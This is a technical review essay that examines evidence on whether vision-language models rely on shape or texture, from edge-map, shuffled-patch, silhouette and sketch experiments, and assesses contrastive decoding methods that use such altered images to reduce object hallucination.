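The two-route model accounts for the CLIP results. CLIP was right on 84.5% of the pictures without texture and 94.0% of those without the original arrangement. Suppose these are the shares of pictures for which its shape route and its texture route work, and that the routes are independent. Then both work for 79.4% of pictures, only texture for 14.6% and only shape for 5.1%. Removing a cue affects only the pictures that depend on it, and more pictures depend on texture, so texture looks more important. When the cues conflict, the result depends mostly on the large group for which both routes work. If CLIP follows shape for about 69% of that group,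 its shape bias comes to 60%, as observed. The two experiments used different pictures, so this calculation shows that the results are compatible but does not estimate how CLIP works.

For Llama 4 Scout, both tests measure capability, and the difference is in the stimuli. The flat shapes were nameless blobs, whereas the 3D scenes contained models of real objects. The 3D materials also changed appearance with the lighting, while a flat texture changed only in rotation from panel to panel.

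## The argument from edge maps and shuffled patches to reliance on texture

Gavrikov and colleagues report that LLaVA-1.5 follows shape more often than texture when the two conflict. Chandhok and colleagues tested the same model by removing cues and concluded that VLMs rely on texture more than shape. These findings could both be true, because which cue a model prefers in a conflict is different from how much it relies on each one. But it isn't clear that edge maps and a 4×4 shuffle can show that VLMs rely more on texture.

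Chandhok and colleagues presented their study at a conference in July 2025, but a first version appeared in August 2024, when the newest model they tested, LLaVA-NeXT, was among the best open VLMs. Most of the study is about where VLMs lose visual information. For example, on fifteen dog breeds, a linear probe on LLaVA-1.5's encoder was right 91.9% of the time, while the model's written answers were right only 19.9%. The study compares edge maps with shuffled patches in a single paragraph.

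### The experiment

Chandhok and colleagues used photographs from a version of COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes, that includes a mask of the foreground object in each picture. They made edge maps with the learned detector RCF, following Mummadi and colleagues, and shuffled the photographs in a 4×4 grid. The models had to choose the central object from a list. The wider study covers seven VLMs, but only three have results for these pictures. The table shows the accuracy of these three models' written answers and the share of that accuracy they retained.

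| Model | Original (%) | Edge map (%) | 4×4 shuffle (%) | Retained on edge maps (%) | Retained on shuffles (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT | 67.5 | 52.4 | 65.2 | 77.6 | 96.6 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 68.1 | 53.2 | 66.5 | 78.1 | 97.7 |
| InstructBLIP | 60.0 | 50.1 | 53.0 | 83.5 | 88.3 |

LLaVA-NeXT lost 15.1 points on edge maps and 2.3 on shuffled pictures, while LLaVA-1.5 lost 14.9 and 1.6. The gap was much smaller for InstructBLIP, which lost 9.9 points on edge maps and 7.0 on shuffled pictures.

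Chandhok and colleagues list the classes and the number of pictures for their other datasets but not for COCO, so readers can't correct these figures for guessing or calculate confidence intervals. The correction for guessing would probably be small. If COCO had fifteen classes, as the other datasets do, the correction would lower LLaVA-NeXT's retention on edge maps from 78% to 75%.

The number of pictures matters more. If there were 500, and a model got 30% of them right in only one of the two altered versions, the difference between its two scores would have a 95% margin of error of nearly 5 points. The LLaVA models' gap of about 13 points would be well outside that margin, but InstructBLIP's gap of 2.9 points could be due to chance.

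### Silhouettes, backgrounds and ordinary corruptions

Replacing the background of the same COCO pictures with a plain one raised the LLaVA models' written scores by about 5 points, presumably because the picture contained nothing else to name. Blurring the background instead raised LLaVA-NeXT's score by 6.7 points to 74.2%, its best result.

Chandhok and colleagues also replaced the object with a solid silhouette, leaving the background in place. All three models then scored between 41% and 42%. When the silhouette was on a white background instead, InstructBLIP's score fell to 19.4%, so the original background had contributed about 22 points. A shuffled picture keeps all the surfaces in the background, so some of the correct answers on shuffled pictures may come from them.

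Ordinary corruptions generally did less harm than edge maps. Chandhok and colleagues tested these on Pascal VOC, an easier set with fifteen everyday classes, so the scores aren't directly comparable with those on COCO. They applied four kinds of noise, two kinds of blur, and snow. These are some of the scores for written answers:

| Pictures | LLaVA-NeXT (%) | LLaVA-1.5 (%) | InstructBLIP (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
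| Original | 94.1 | 90.2 | 70.0 |
| Snow | 92.9 | 91.6 | 70.5 |
| Gaussian noise | 83.0 | 85.0 | 68.0 |
| Defocus blur | 86.8 | 86.4 | 71.0 |
| Average of all seven corruptions | 87.3 | 87.4 | 69.5 |

Defocus blur is the most informative of these about texture, because it removes fine surface detail but leaves colours and large shapes. LLaVA-NeXT retained 92% of its accuracy under it and LLaVA-1.5 retained 96%. Those losses are small for models that are said to depend on texture, though the blur may have been too mild to remove coarser patterns such as a zebra's stripes.

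### The inference in five premises

Chandhok and colleagues conclude that VLMs, "contrary to humans, rely on texture over shape information for their decision making". They call this an important deficiency that may affect how well the models generalise. The conclusion needs five premises, some of which they leave unstated:

1. A 4×4 shuffle destroys shape.
2. An edge map keeps shape and removes the other cues.
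3. The two changes are comparable in strength.
4. A larger drop in accuracy means greater reliance on whatever the change removed.
5. People rely on shape over texture.

### How much shape a 4×4 shuffle destroys

A 4×4 shuffle leaves many object parts intact, especially in COCO, where objects often fill only a small area of the picture. A model could therefore do well on the shuffled pictures while relying entirely on local shape.

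*SDCD* (2026) draws a similar conclusion from shuffling alone. It reports that a Vision Transformer stayed accurate on 500 shuffled ImageNet pictures and that CLIP stayed accurate when matching shuffled pictures with captions, and it infers that these encoders add up local texture. But the patches preserve local shape as well as local texture, so high accuracy on shuffled pictures can't show which of the two an encoder uses.

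The 4×4 shuffle that Chandhok and colleagues used can detect a strong dependence on unbroken contours or on the arrangement of parts. At this grid size, the older ResNet-50 that Burgert and colleagues tested lost nearly half its accuracy, as did the network that Kihara and colleagues trained with an event-camera teacher. Chandhok and colleagues found almost no such dependence in the LLaVA models. For most of these pictures, the models evidently don't need the global shape as long as the pieces keep their surfaces, parts and local contours.

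That defence supports a narrower claim than the first premise. The small drop is evidence against heavy reliance on global shape, but it provides almost no evidence about reliance on local shape.

### What else edge maps remove

The 15-point drop combines the effects of lost texture, lost colour and shading, the unfamiliar look of edge maps, and any contours that RCF missed.

A probe on LLaVA-NeXT's encoder was right on 47.9% of silhouettes against white, 62.0% of edge maps and 88.2% of photographs of the object against white. If the edge maps showed only the object, adding internal contours to the outline raised the probe's accuracy by about 14 points, and adding surfaces raised it by another 26.

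The edge maps may not have shown the object alone. Chandhok and colleagues say that edge maps remove the background, but they describe only running RCF, which would also trace a sofa or a picture frame. If the researchers did remove the background, the original photograph is the wrong baseline, because a plain background alone made the task easier. LLaVA-NeXT's written answers lost about 20 points from the plain-background score, rather than the 15 measured from the photograph. If the researchers kept the background, its stray lines may have made the object harder to find.

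CLIP retained 98% of its accuracy on greyscale pictures in the experiment by Burgert and colleagues, so Chandhok and colleagues could reply that colour is unlikely to explain much of the drop. That reply is reasonable, but it assumes that colour matters as little in an edge map as in a photograph. A model can recognise a lemon in greyscale by its dimpled skin, but if that texture is missing too, colour may be the only thing that distinguishes a lemon from a lime.

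They could also reply that unfamiliarity affects both sides of the comparison, since hardly any ordinary photographs look like a shuffled grid. But each square of a shuffled picture still looks like part of a photograph, while almost no region of an edge map does. CLIP's training on internet pictures probably included some drawings, which may reduce the effect of unfamiliarity for LLaVA, but Chandhok and colleagues didn't measure this.

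The edge-map scores can also support the view that shape matters in recognition. Without colour, shading or texture, the LLaVA models still retained 78% of their accuracy, so they have a considerable ability to use contours.

### One strength for each transformation

Chandhok and colleagues tested one edge map per picture and one grid size, 4×4, which is fairly mild for a modern encoder. In Burgert and colleagues' experiment, CLIP lost little accuracy at 3×3 but retained only 76% of it at 6×6, slightly less than the 78% that the LLaVA models retained on edge maps.

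The comparison is indirect because the two studies used different pictures, classes and scoring, but it suggests that a 6×6 shuffle might have lowered LLaVA's score as much as the edge maps did. If so, Chandhok and colleagues would have had equal grounds for concluding that shape matters as much as texture.

The best defence of the 4×4 grid is that it is a standard setting in earlier work, so it was not chosen to favour the conclusion. That answers a charge of bias, but the shuffling may still be too mild for this comparison. A finer grid would make it stronger, but might also remove some of the texture.

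### From a larger drop to greater reliance

Even when the two transformations are equally strong, a small drop in accuracy on shuffled pictures may only show that the model can use other cues in place of global shape. Accuracy on edge maps is closer to a measure of how well the model can use shape than of how much it relies on shape.

Besides their own networks, Kihara and colleagues tested one trained on photographs repainted in various styles, a standard way to increase shape bias. Its accuracy under patch shuffling and patch rotation was similar to the ordinary network's. A network can therefore follow shape more often when shape and texture conflict without becoming more sensitive to shuffled patches, so the LLaVA models' small drop doesn't imply a low shape bias.

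A supporter of the argument could drop the claim about preference and make a practical one. If a VLM loses 15 points when surfaces disappear and only 2 when the layout does, a user who cares about accuracy should worry more about unusual surfaces. This is reasonable if "surfaces" means texture, colour and shading together. The data don't separate texture from the other two, so they can't support a claim about texture in particular.

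### The missing comparison with people

Chandhok and colleagues did not test people. The contrast with human vision relies on earlier work, mainly the 2019 study of conflict pictures. That study measured which cue was preferred, whereas the new results come from removing cues, so the contrast is between two different measures.

Burgert and colleagues provide the best direct comparison of people and models when cues are removed. People and CLIP kept nearly the same share of their accuracy on shuffled photographs. People, too, can name most everyday objects from large pieces, so the LLaVA models' high scores on a 4×4 shuffle are not evidence that these models see in an unusual way.

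Edge maps could still reveal a difference between people and models. People recognise line drawings easily, and they might retain far more than 78% of their accuracy on the COCO edge maps. Or the clutter in many of the maps might hinder them as much as it hindered the models. Asking twenty people to name the objects in those maps would largely answer the question.

### Where the accuracy is lost

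The linear probes help locate the loss. The table shows the drop, in percentage points, from the original pictures for the probes at three stages and for the written answers.

| Model and pictures | Encoder | Projection | Language-model output | Written answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT, edge maps | 15.5 | 14.4 | 14.8 | 15.1 |
| LLaVA-NeXT, shuffle | 4.0 | 4.4 | 2.8 | 2.3 |
| LLaVA-1.5, edge maps | 15.6 | 16.1 | 14.5 | 14.9 |
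| LLaVA-1.5, shuffle | 4.4 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| InstructBLIP, edge maps | 7.5 | 10.1 | 9.2 | 9.9 |
| InstructBLIP, shuffle | 1.7 | 3.4 | 8.7 | 7.0 |

In the LLaVA models, all of the loss on edge maps is already in the encoder's features. The language model adds its own errors, but no more than it does with photographs. LLaVA-NeXT's written answers scored 10.0 points below the encoder probe on the original photographs and 9.6 points below it on edge maps. So when the model recognises a cat, it is probably no more likely to fail to write "cat" for an edge map than for a photograph.

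The shuffle, by contrast, causes a larger drop in the LLaVA encoders than in the written answers. Chandhok and colleagues describe the drops in the encoder and the projection as large, but they are only 4.0 to 4.5 points. In discussing ordinary corruptions, they suggest that the written answers look robust because the language model wasn't using all of the encoder's information. The same explanation would fit the shuffle, which may spoil details that never affected the answers.

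#### The training of the probes

Chandhok and colleagues say they trained the probes on one set of pictures and tested them on another, but they don't say whether they trained the edge-map probes on photographs or on edge maps. How to interpret a drop in performance depends on which they used.

If the probes were trained on photographs, they might fail on edge maps because the features for "cat" have shifted, even though the encoder still distinguishes cats from dogs. If they were trained on edge maps, they could adapt to that shift, so a 15-point drop would suggest that the encoder had lost information or stored it in a form that a simple classifier can't read.

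The figures weakly suggest that the probes were trained on photographs. LLaVA's language model had no special training on edge maps, and its written answers lost almost exactly as much as the encoder probe did. A probe trained on edge maps would probably have lost less. If the probes were trained on photographs, part of the encoder's apparent loss may come from a mismatch between its features and the probe.

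#### The effect of averaging the tokens

The probes received only the average of a picture's token vectors, which does not depend on the order of the tokens. Shuffling the patches can therefore lower a probe's accuracy only if it changes the token vectors themselves, for example because the encoder mixes in context from new neighbours.

At LLaVA-1.5's input size of 336 pixels, a 4×4 shuffle cuts the picture along the boundaries of the encoder's squares. If Chandhok and colleagues shuffled the pictures at that size, the encoder started from the same squares as before, in different positions. This design is part of the reason the drop in the probes was small.

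Another experiment in the study shows that such probes can badly understate how much layout information an encoder captures. The models had to identify whether one object was left of, right of, above or below another in computer-generated scenes, where guessing would score 25%. A probe on the encoder of the larger LLaVA-1.5 scored 50.5%, but the model's written answers scored 74.0%. The smaller LLaVA-1.5's language model scored only 25.6% without any picture, so general knowledge can't explain the difference, and the encoder must have passed on more about the layout than the probe found.

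Averaging is one likely reason. Another is that the probe received no question, so it couldn't tell whether to locate the dog relative to the cat or the cat relative to the dog. A probe that could distinguish only side-by-side pairs from stacked ones would score 50%, and the encoder probes for all the models scored between 47.0% and 50.5%. Chandhok and colleagues instead conclude that visual encoders fail to capture arrangement. That is unlikely as a general claim, because Cui and colleagues later located objects almost perfectly from individual tokens.

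LLaVA's language model receives every token separately, so averaging can't explain why the scores for the written answers fell so little. The drops of 1.6 and 2.3 points are therefore the most reliable evidence that these models can name most objects without the original arrangement of patches.

### The smaller gap in InstructBLIP

InstructBLIP lost 2.9 points more on edge maps than on shuffled pictures, while the LLaVA models lost about 13 points more. Two differences that arise at separate stages seem to account for this.

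First, InstructBLIP uses a larger encoder, ViT-G/14, while both LLaVA models use CLIP's ViT-L/14. InstructBLIP's probe lost 7.5 points on edge maps, compared with about 15.5 for the LLaVA models. A larger encoder may represent contours better, but this one was also trained differently, which could explain the smaller loss.

The second difference is that the drop on shuffled pictures grew after the encoder, from 1.7 points in the encoder to 3.4 after the Q-Former and 8.7 at the language model's output. In the LLaVA models, the drop shrank. The Q-Former may gather information badly when parts of an object are scattered, or the question about the central object may mislead it after a shuffle. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiment doesn't test them.

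In the encoder, InstructBLIP resembles the LLaVA models. Edge maps hurt it about four times as much as shuffling did, close to the ratio for both LLaVA models. The gap narrows only because the later stages handle shuffled pictures worse. InstructBLIP's language model may simply be more easily disrupted, which someone looking only at the written answers could mistake for greater use of shape than in LLaVA.

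InstructBLIP's written answers are also an unreliable measure. Changing a plain background from black to white lowered its score by 4.9 points, more than the gap between edge maps and shuffles, even though the change removed no cue from the object. On the original Pascal VOC pictures, a probe on the language model's output was right 95.0% of the time, compared with 70.0% for the written answers. The written answers often miss information that the model's features contain, and how often they do could depend on the kind of picture.

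### The strongest supportable conclusion

These results support a conclusion only about LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-NeXT on COCO photographs of everyday objects. Both models can still name most of the objects they normally recognise when a 4×4 shuffle breaks up the global arrangement but leaves pieces of the original surfaces. They do worse on RCF contours, which lack colour, shading and texture, but still name more than half of the objects correctly. This difference is already present in the models' encoders.

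That result rules out the idea that these models depend heavily on seeing a complete outline, and it suggests that they may struggle with objects that have lost their usual surfaces. It doesn't show that they use the texture of fur more than the shape of an ear, because a shuffled patch can contain both.

### Silhouettes and sketches on newer models

By October 2026, the three models in the table were at least two years old. No study appears to have repeated both tests, using edge maps and shuffled patches of the same photographs, on current Qwen, InternVL, Gemini, GPT or Claude models. Several studies have used related pictures.

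The closest test of shape is *BareBones* (Baranwal, Yadav and Rajora, 2026), which tested 26 VLMs on full-colour pictures and white silhouettes on black from six datasets. One dataset has 1,160 Pokémon, cartoon creatures that many people know by their outlines from a quiz in the television series. The table shows some of the scores on that dataset.

| Model | Full colour (%) | Silhouette (%) | Retained (%) |
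|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 27.6 | 27.4 | 99 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 65.1 | 53.1 | 82 |
| GPT-4.1 | 79.0 | 49.5 | 63 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 77.2 | 30.0 | 39 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.2 | 23.0 | 29 |
| Qwen3-VL 4B | 13.4 | 3.1 | 23 |

Baranwal and colleagues call the drop a "Texture Bias Cliff" and describe it as universal, but retention ranged from 23% to 99%. The silhouettes also lack colour, background and internal contours, so the drop measures the loss of all these along with texture. Some silhouettes are probably ambiguous to anyone. No model recognised the silhouette of a green mamba, for instance, but snakes have similar outlines.

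The test was also harder because answers had to match the expected name exactly and the silhouettes were at most 200 pixels on their longest side. Some of the figures are also inconsistent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 53.1% on all the Pokémon silhouettes, but only 33.6% in a breakdown for the first generation, where the models supposedly do best.

By contrast, accuracy barely changed on their dataset of thin objects such as combs and mops, where sixteen open models averaged 47.5% in full colour and 46.5% in silhouette. Baranwal and colleagues explain that these objects have little surface texture to lose. The result also shows that VLMs can identify objects from global shape alone when the outline is distinctive. Baranwal and colleagues suggest edge maps as a next step, but they tested neither edge maps nor shuffled pictures.

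Sketches drawn by people are closer to edge maps. In *What Sketches Tell Us about LVLMs*, Utintu, Bourouis and colleagues (2026) showed sketches to nine VLMs, including GPT-5 nano, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen2.5-VL. They gave each model the name of the object and a list of its parts, and asked in what order someone had drawn them. Claude Haiku 4.5 came closest to the usual human order. But when the researchers blanked the sketch, withheld it or swapped it for another, the results indicated that the models' knowledge of drawing order came from the language model, so a good score on this task isn't evidence that a model recognises shapes.

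In a second, more relevant part of the study, Utintu and colleagues examined attention in five older open models, including LLaVA-1.5, and found a few units that focus on the part named in a question, such as the handle of a cup. These units located parts in sketches without extra training. In a pilot experiment, the researchers compared photographs, greyscale pictures and three increasingly sparse levels of sketch, and found that the units located parts much less accurately as the drawings got sparser. Unlike edge maps, these graded sketches provide a series of steps between a full picture and a few lines. The study didn't measure how often the models could name the objects.

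### Altered novel objects, judged by people and VLMs

In *Would you still call this Dax?*, Tür, Kamath and colleagues (2026) compared current VLMs with people. They generated pictures of 90 objects. Thirty were familiar, thirty combined features of known things, such as a lion with bird feathers, and thirty resembled nothing real. The researchers gave each object a made-up name, then altered the pictures in eleven ways, usually over twenty levels, each made from the one before.

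In the main comparison, a model or person saw an original image with its new name beside an altered version, and rated from 1 to 7 whether both could have that name. Thirty people gave 2,400 ratings of 800 pairs. The models were Qwen2-VL 7B, Idefics-3 8B, Molmo-2 8B, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Both people and models lowered their ratings most when an object gained or lost parts or when its shape was deformed. Changes to texture and colour had less effect, although GPT-4o mini and Molmo-2 showed some sensitivity to texture. Human and model ratings had correlations of 0.69 to 0.93, depending on the model and the kind of change. This evidence suggests that VLMs are broadly similar to people in giving shape more weight than texture when judging what an object should be called.

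The models, however, gave much higher ratings than people did. Halfway through the series of part removals or deformations, people's average rating fell below 3, while most models stayed between 4 and 6. To check whether Qwen2-VL simply tended to agree, Tür and colleagues showed it pairs of completely different objects. It rated 30% of these pairs 6, so some of its high ratings for altered objects probably reflect a tendency to agree.

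The tasks are different, so this result doesn't necessarily contradict that of Chandhok and colleagues, although it appears to. With both pictures in view, a model can detect that a leg is missing and reject the name. This judgement concerns which changes matter to a name, and it doesn't show which cues the model would need to recognise the object in a photograph. A model could rate shape as essential and still depend on fur to identify a cat.

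Neither study matched the strength of its changes to texture and shape. In Tür and colleagues' study, twenty successive removals can leave very little of an object, while twenty steps towards a slimy surface leave all its parts in place. If unequal strength weakens the other study's case for texture, it also weakens Tür and colleagues' case for shape. They also found that 18 of 100 sampled changes were flawed.

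### Repeating the test now

The LLaVA results may not apply to the latest models. *Hard Vision, Easy Vision* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra reached human level on two-dimensional spatial reasoning, with a score of 96.0. A model that is much better at judging where things are might also make more use of the arrangement of an object's parts, or it might ignore the arrangement when asked only to identify the object.

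Newer models may also have been trained on shuffled pictures. *Visual Jigsaw Post-Training Improves MLLMs* (2025) describes a method that trains VLMs to recover the original order of the pieces in a 3×3 shuffle. Its 118,000 training pictures come from COCO, which Chandhok and colleagues also used. A model trained this way might reassemble the cat before naming it, so its high accuracy on shuffled pictures would no longer suggest that it can recognise objects without global shape.

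Researchers could repeat the comparison of written answers on closed models such as GPT, Gemini and Claude, because it does not require access to a model's internal features. Linear probes do require that access, so researchers could check whether the loss still begins in the encoder only on open models such as Qwen and InternVL.

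## Shuffled and edge images as a means of correcting answers

Researchers also use shuffled pictures and edge maps to correct a VLM's answers as it generates them. If an answer scores almost as well on the altered picture as on the original, the evidence for it may be weak, so a program lowers its score. Two methods from 2026 apply this idea to shape and texture. If they improve a model's answers, the improvement could also indicate which cues caused its mistakes.

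### Contrastive decoding

Contrastive decoding was first used with text-only models. It ran a weak model alongside a strong one and penalised words that were probable mainly under the weak model. *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding* (2023) adapted the idea to VLMs to reduce object hallucination, in which a model mentions objects that aren't in the picture. Its method, VCD, runs one model twice, once on the original picture and once on a copy with random noise added.

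At each step, a language model gives every possible next token a score, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities. If $z(y)$ is the score of token $y$ with the original picture and $z'(y)$ its score with the altered one, the corrected score is

$$z_{\text{cd}}(y) = (1 + \alpha)\, z(y) - \alpha\, z'(y)$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction. This equals $z(y) + \alpha\,(z(y) - z'(y))$, so a token gains if the alteration lowered its score and loses if the alteration raised it.

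Suppose a picture shows a furry cushion on a sofa, and the model is choosing between "cat" and "cushion". Shuffling the picture preserves the fur but breaks up the cushion's outline. With $\alpha = 1$, the scores might be:

| Answer | Original picture | Shuffled picture | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "cat" | 5.0 | 4.9 | 2 × 5.0 − 4.9 = 5.1 |
| "cushion" | 4.6 | 3.0 | 2 × 4.6 − 3.0 = 6.2 |

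The correction changes the answer from "cat", with a probability of 60%, to "cushion", with a probability of 75%. But if the four scores were the same and the picture showed a real cat curled up tightly enough to look like a cushion, the correction would replace a right answer with a wrong one.

Subtraction can also promote absurd answers. If "tractor" scored 1.0 on the original and −5.0 on the shuffled picture, its corrected score would be 7.0, the highest of the three. Most methods therefore add a plausibility constraint, which excludes any token whose original probability is below $\beta$ times the highest. With $\beta = 0.1$, the constraint excludes "tractor" because it was about 2% as probable as "cat" on the original picture.

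### Subtracting a shuffled view

*SDCD*, a paper from January 2026, argues that local texture causes some hallucinations. Its remedy, Structure-Disrupted Contrastive Decoding, uses a shuffled picture as the altered view. In a preliminary test on 1,000 pictures, the researchers asked the model whether a given object was present. Shuffling sharply lowered the score of "Yes" when the object was present, but raised it when the object was absent, enough to exceed the score of "No" on average. Subtracting the shuffled scores should therefore help the model answer correctly in both cases.

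For LLaVA-1.5, the method shuffles squares 14 pixels wide, the same size as the encoder's patches. It uses $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 0.1$ and strengthens the model's attention to the image tokens in both runs.

The main test used POPE's questions, which ask whether an object is present in a picture. The absent objects are chosen at random, from common objects ("popular"), or from objects that often appear alongside those in the picture ("adversarial"). The table shows LLaVA-1.5's accuracy, with the question sets ordered by how often the uncorrected model answered "Yes". That share can be calculated from the reported precision and recall because the right answer is "Yes" for exactly half the questions.

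| Question set | "Yes" answers, uncorrected (%) | Accuracy, uncorrected (%) | With noise view (%) | With shuffled view (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, random | 39.2 | 82.9 | 84.9 | 85.9 |
| COCO, popular | 41.0 | 81.1 | 82.4 | 83.4 |
| COCO, adversarial | 43.4 | 78.6 | 79.9 | 80.9 |
| A-OKVQA, random | 45.2 | 84.0 | 85.0 | 86.3 |
| GQA, random | 45.3 | 83.6 | 84.8 | 85.7 |
| A-OKVQA, popular | 49.0 | 80.2 | 80.6 | 80.9 |
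| GQA, popular | 51.0 | 77.9 | 78.1 | 76.5 |
| GQA, adversarial | 54.0 | 75.2 | 75.5 | 74.5 |
| A-OKVQA, adversarial | 54.3 | 74.3 | 74.9 | 73.9 |

The shuffled view increased the share of "Yes" answers on all nine sets. It raised accuracy on the six where LLaVA had answered "Yes" less than half the time and lowered it on the three where LLaVA had done so more than half the time. Much of its effect therefore seems to come from making "Yes" more likely overall, which improves accuracy when a model answers "No" too often but otherwise reduces it.

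The paper's test of different subtraction strengths supports this reading. On the 3,000 questions of the random COCO set, LLaVA scored 84.6% with $\alpha = 0$, which means nothing is subtracted. This was 1.7 points above ordinary decoding, presumably because of the stronger attention and the plausibility constraint. Raising $\alpha$ to 2 added another 1.2 points. The reported precision and recall imply that correct "Yes" answers rose from about 1,099 to 1,165, but false ones also rose, from about 61 to 92. So the subtraction made LLaVA report absent objects more often, the opposite of what one would expect from the preliminary test.

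The results for Qwen2.5-VL are more favourable. On the same questions, the shuffled view raised its accuracy from 81.7% to 85.6%, compared with 82.7% for the noise view. The model accepted many more objects that were present without accepting more absent ones. But for the older Qwen-VL, the noise view gave higher accuracy than the shuffled view on all nine sets. *SDCD* attributes this to a component that mixes information from different patches before it reaches the language model, much as InstructBLIP's Q-Former does.

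The largest gain was in written descriptions. LLaVA mentioned at least one absent object in 55.6% of its captions without correction, 57.0% with the noise view and 18.6% with the shuffled view. Another method, PAI, reached 38.2% by strengthening attention to the picture and subtracting a prediction from text alone. Stronger attention may therefore also account for much of the improvement with the shuffled view, but the paper tested the method without it ($\alpha = 0$) only on POPE. The captions also seem to have left out more of the objects that were present, since a score combining precision and recall fell from 72.2 to 70.7.

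On MME, a broader test of perception and reasoning, LLaVA's perception score rose from 1,230 to 1,348. Its score for judging positions rose from 85 to 125, but its scores for colour and reading text fell.

### Gains without a useful contrast

Yin, Si and Wang (2025), in *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, found the same push towards "Yes" in VCD and in a method that discards most of the image tokens. They then tested two sham corrections that had nothing to do with hallucination. On the random COCO questions, LLaVA-1.5 scored 87.1% with greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable answer, and 88.6% with VCD. With the sham corrections, it scored 87.6% when told to answer "Yes" if possible and 89.6% when close decisions were changed to "Yes".

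The plausibility constraint can also raise scores by itself when a model samples its answers according to their probabilities. Yin and colleagues describe a case where LLaVA assigned 91.2% to the correct answer "No" and 8.8% to "Yes". Sampling would give the wrong answer 8.8% of the time, but the constraint excludes "Yes" because 8.8% is less than a tenth of 91.2%. On one set of GQA questions, the constraint alone raised LLaVA's accuracy from 83.8% to 85.4%, more than half of VCD's gain.

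This matters for the shuffled view because *SDCD* used random sampling, and its best score on the random COCO questions, 85.9%, is below the 87.1% that Yin and colleagues report for greedy decoding. The two studies may differ in details such as prompt wording, but greedy decoding needs no second picture, so *SDCD* should have included it as a baseline.

Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, examined LLaVA-1.5 for evidence that the correction targets errors. When the model wrongly answered "Yes", VCD pushed it further towards "Yes" in 96.5% of cases. Adding the same constant to the score of "Yes" for every question, regardless of the picture, raised accuracy on COCO from 85.5% to 86.9%, more than any of the three contrastive methods they tested.

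They also replaced VCD's correction with random numbers of similar size when LLaVA wrote captions. The share of captions that mentioned an absent object was 51.4% with random numbers, 57.2% with VCD and 50.0% with greedy decoding. Neither study tested a shuffled view, and greedy decoding probably can't explain the 18.6% in *SDCD*.

### Subtracting an edge view and a jigsaw view

Qiu and colleagues developed Shape-Texture Dual-Path Contrastive Decoding (ST-CD) to correct wrong answers about corrupted pictures. It runs the model on the picture, an edge map of it and a version with its pieces shuffled. Suppose a damaged picture of a dog leads the model towards "bear", which has similar fur, and "wolf", which has a similar shape. The shuffled view should support "bear" and the edge view "wolf", so subtracting the scores from both views leaves "dog" with the highest score.

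The method weights the two corrections by the entropy of the model's probabilities for each view:

$$H = -\sum_y p(y) \log p(y)$$

A view with high entropy gets less weight because it is little help in choosing which answer to penalise, as when the model gives ten answers equal probability from an edge map. Qiu and colleagues report that the jigsaw view usually gets more weight for noisy pictures.

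On ImageNet10-C, a set of 20,000 pictures that each have one kind of damage, LLaVA with ST-CD averaged 84.0% over five runs, with a variation of about 0.2 points. Qiu and colleagues also tested LLaVA on eight mixtures of two kinds of damage, such as noise followed by blur, and on pictures with missing regions or heavy compression. They compared ST-CD with VCD and three other methods. ICD leaves the picture intact and adds a misleading instruction, and LCD subtracts a prediction made without the picture. *VACoDe* (2024) chooses an alteration that suits the question, such as a colour change for a question about colour.

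| Method | Mixed damage (%) | Missing regions (%) | Compression (%) | Captions with an absent object (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 45.5 | 81.7 | 62.7 | 28.0 |
| ICD | 53.8 | 92.2 | 73.0 | 24.9 |
| VCD | 54.3 | 92.9 | 73.5 | 26.2 |
| LCD | 55.3 | 94.7 | 75.2 | 23.4 |
| *VACoDe* | 55.5 | 94.7 | 74.9 | 24.1 |
| ST-CD | 57.3 | 95.3 | 75.5 | 22.1 |

ST-CD had the best average in every column and the best score on six of the eight mixtures. It also improved answers to a new set of 1,153 questions that the researchers wrote about photographs with real noise, blur, rain, snow and haze.

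Averaged over three models, ST-CD took 0.56 seconds per picture, compared with 0.37 for VCD and 1.55 for *VACoDe*. It takes about one and a half times as long as VCD because it runs the language model on three views instead of two.

On mixed damage, ST-CD gained 11.8 points over no correction. VCD gained 8.8 points with a view that isn't designed to separate shape from texture. ICD gained 8.3 points without altering the picture, so most of the benefit doesn't require a view that isolates a visual cue. The plausibility constraint might explain much of the shared gain if the uncorrected model sampled its answers. The comparison includes neither greedy decoding nor the constraint alone, so it doesn't show whether this is the case.

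The remaining margin, 1.8 points over *VACoDe*, is larger than the variation between runs on single corruptions. It could come from separating shape and texture, as Qiu and colleagues propose, or from combining two different altered views. Subtracting both a noisy view and a prediction made without the picture would test the second explanation.

### A control for texture

The two methods also imply different causes of error. *SDCD* treats texture as misleading and shape as the remedy, while ST-CD penalises answers that either texture or shape supports on its own. If subtracting an edge map also corrects errors, a gain from subtracting a shuffled picture doesn't show that texture in particular is the cause.

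The effect of piece size raises a further doubt. On the random COCO questions, LLaVA scored 85.9% with 14-pixel pieces, 83.8% with 28-pixel pieces and 82.8% with 56-pixel pieces. It scored 84.6% with nothing subtracted, so if the other settings were the same, subtracting with the two larger sizes lowered the score. Yet the 56-pixel pieces should be the best at exposing answers that rest on texture, because they preserve texture best while still breaking up the overall outline.

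*SDCD* argues that larger pieces keep too much structure for the two views to differ clearly. This is reasonable, since a 56-pixel piece can hold a whole face. But 14-pixel pieces also cut through broad stripes and small parts, so subtracting the shuffled view penalises more than a reliance on texture.

A better control would compare several altered views while keeping $\alpha$, the constraint and the attention settings fixed. One view would keep texture but lose shape, another would keep shape but lose texture, and a third would lose both. The researcher would scale the corrections to the same average size and add two sham corrections, one made of a constant and the other of random numbers.

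The questions also need to separate errors by their likely cause. A model that mistakes a furry cushion for a cat is plausibly misled by texture, while one that reports a nonexistent chair beside a table is more likely relying on how often the two appear together. If texture causes the cushion errors, the view that keeps texture should correct more of them than the other views do, but should have no such advantage on the chair errors. POPE's adversarial questions are poorly suited to this test because they mostly concern objects that often appear together.

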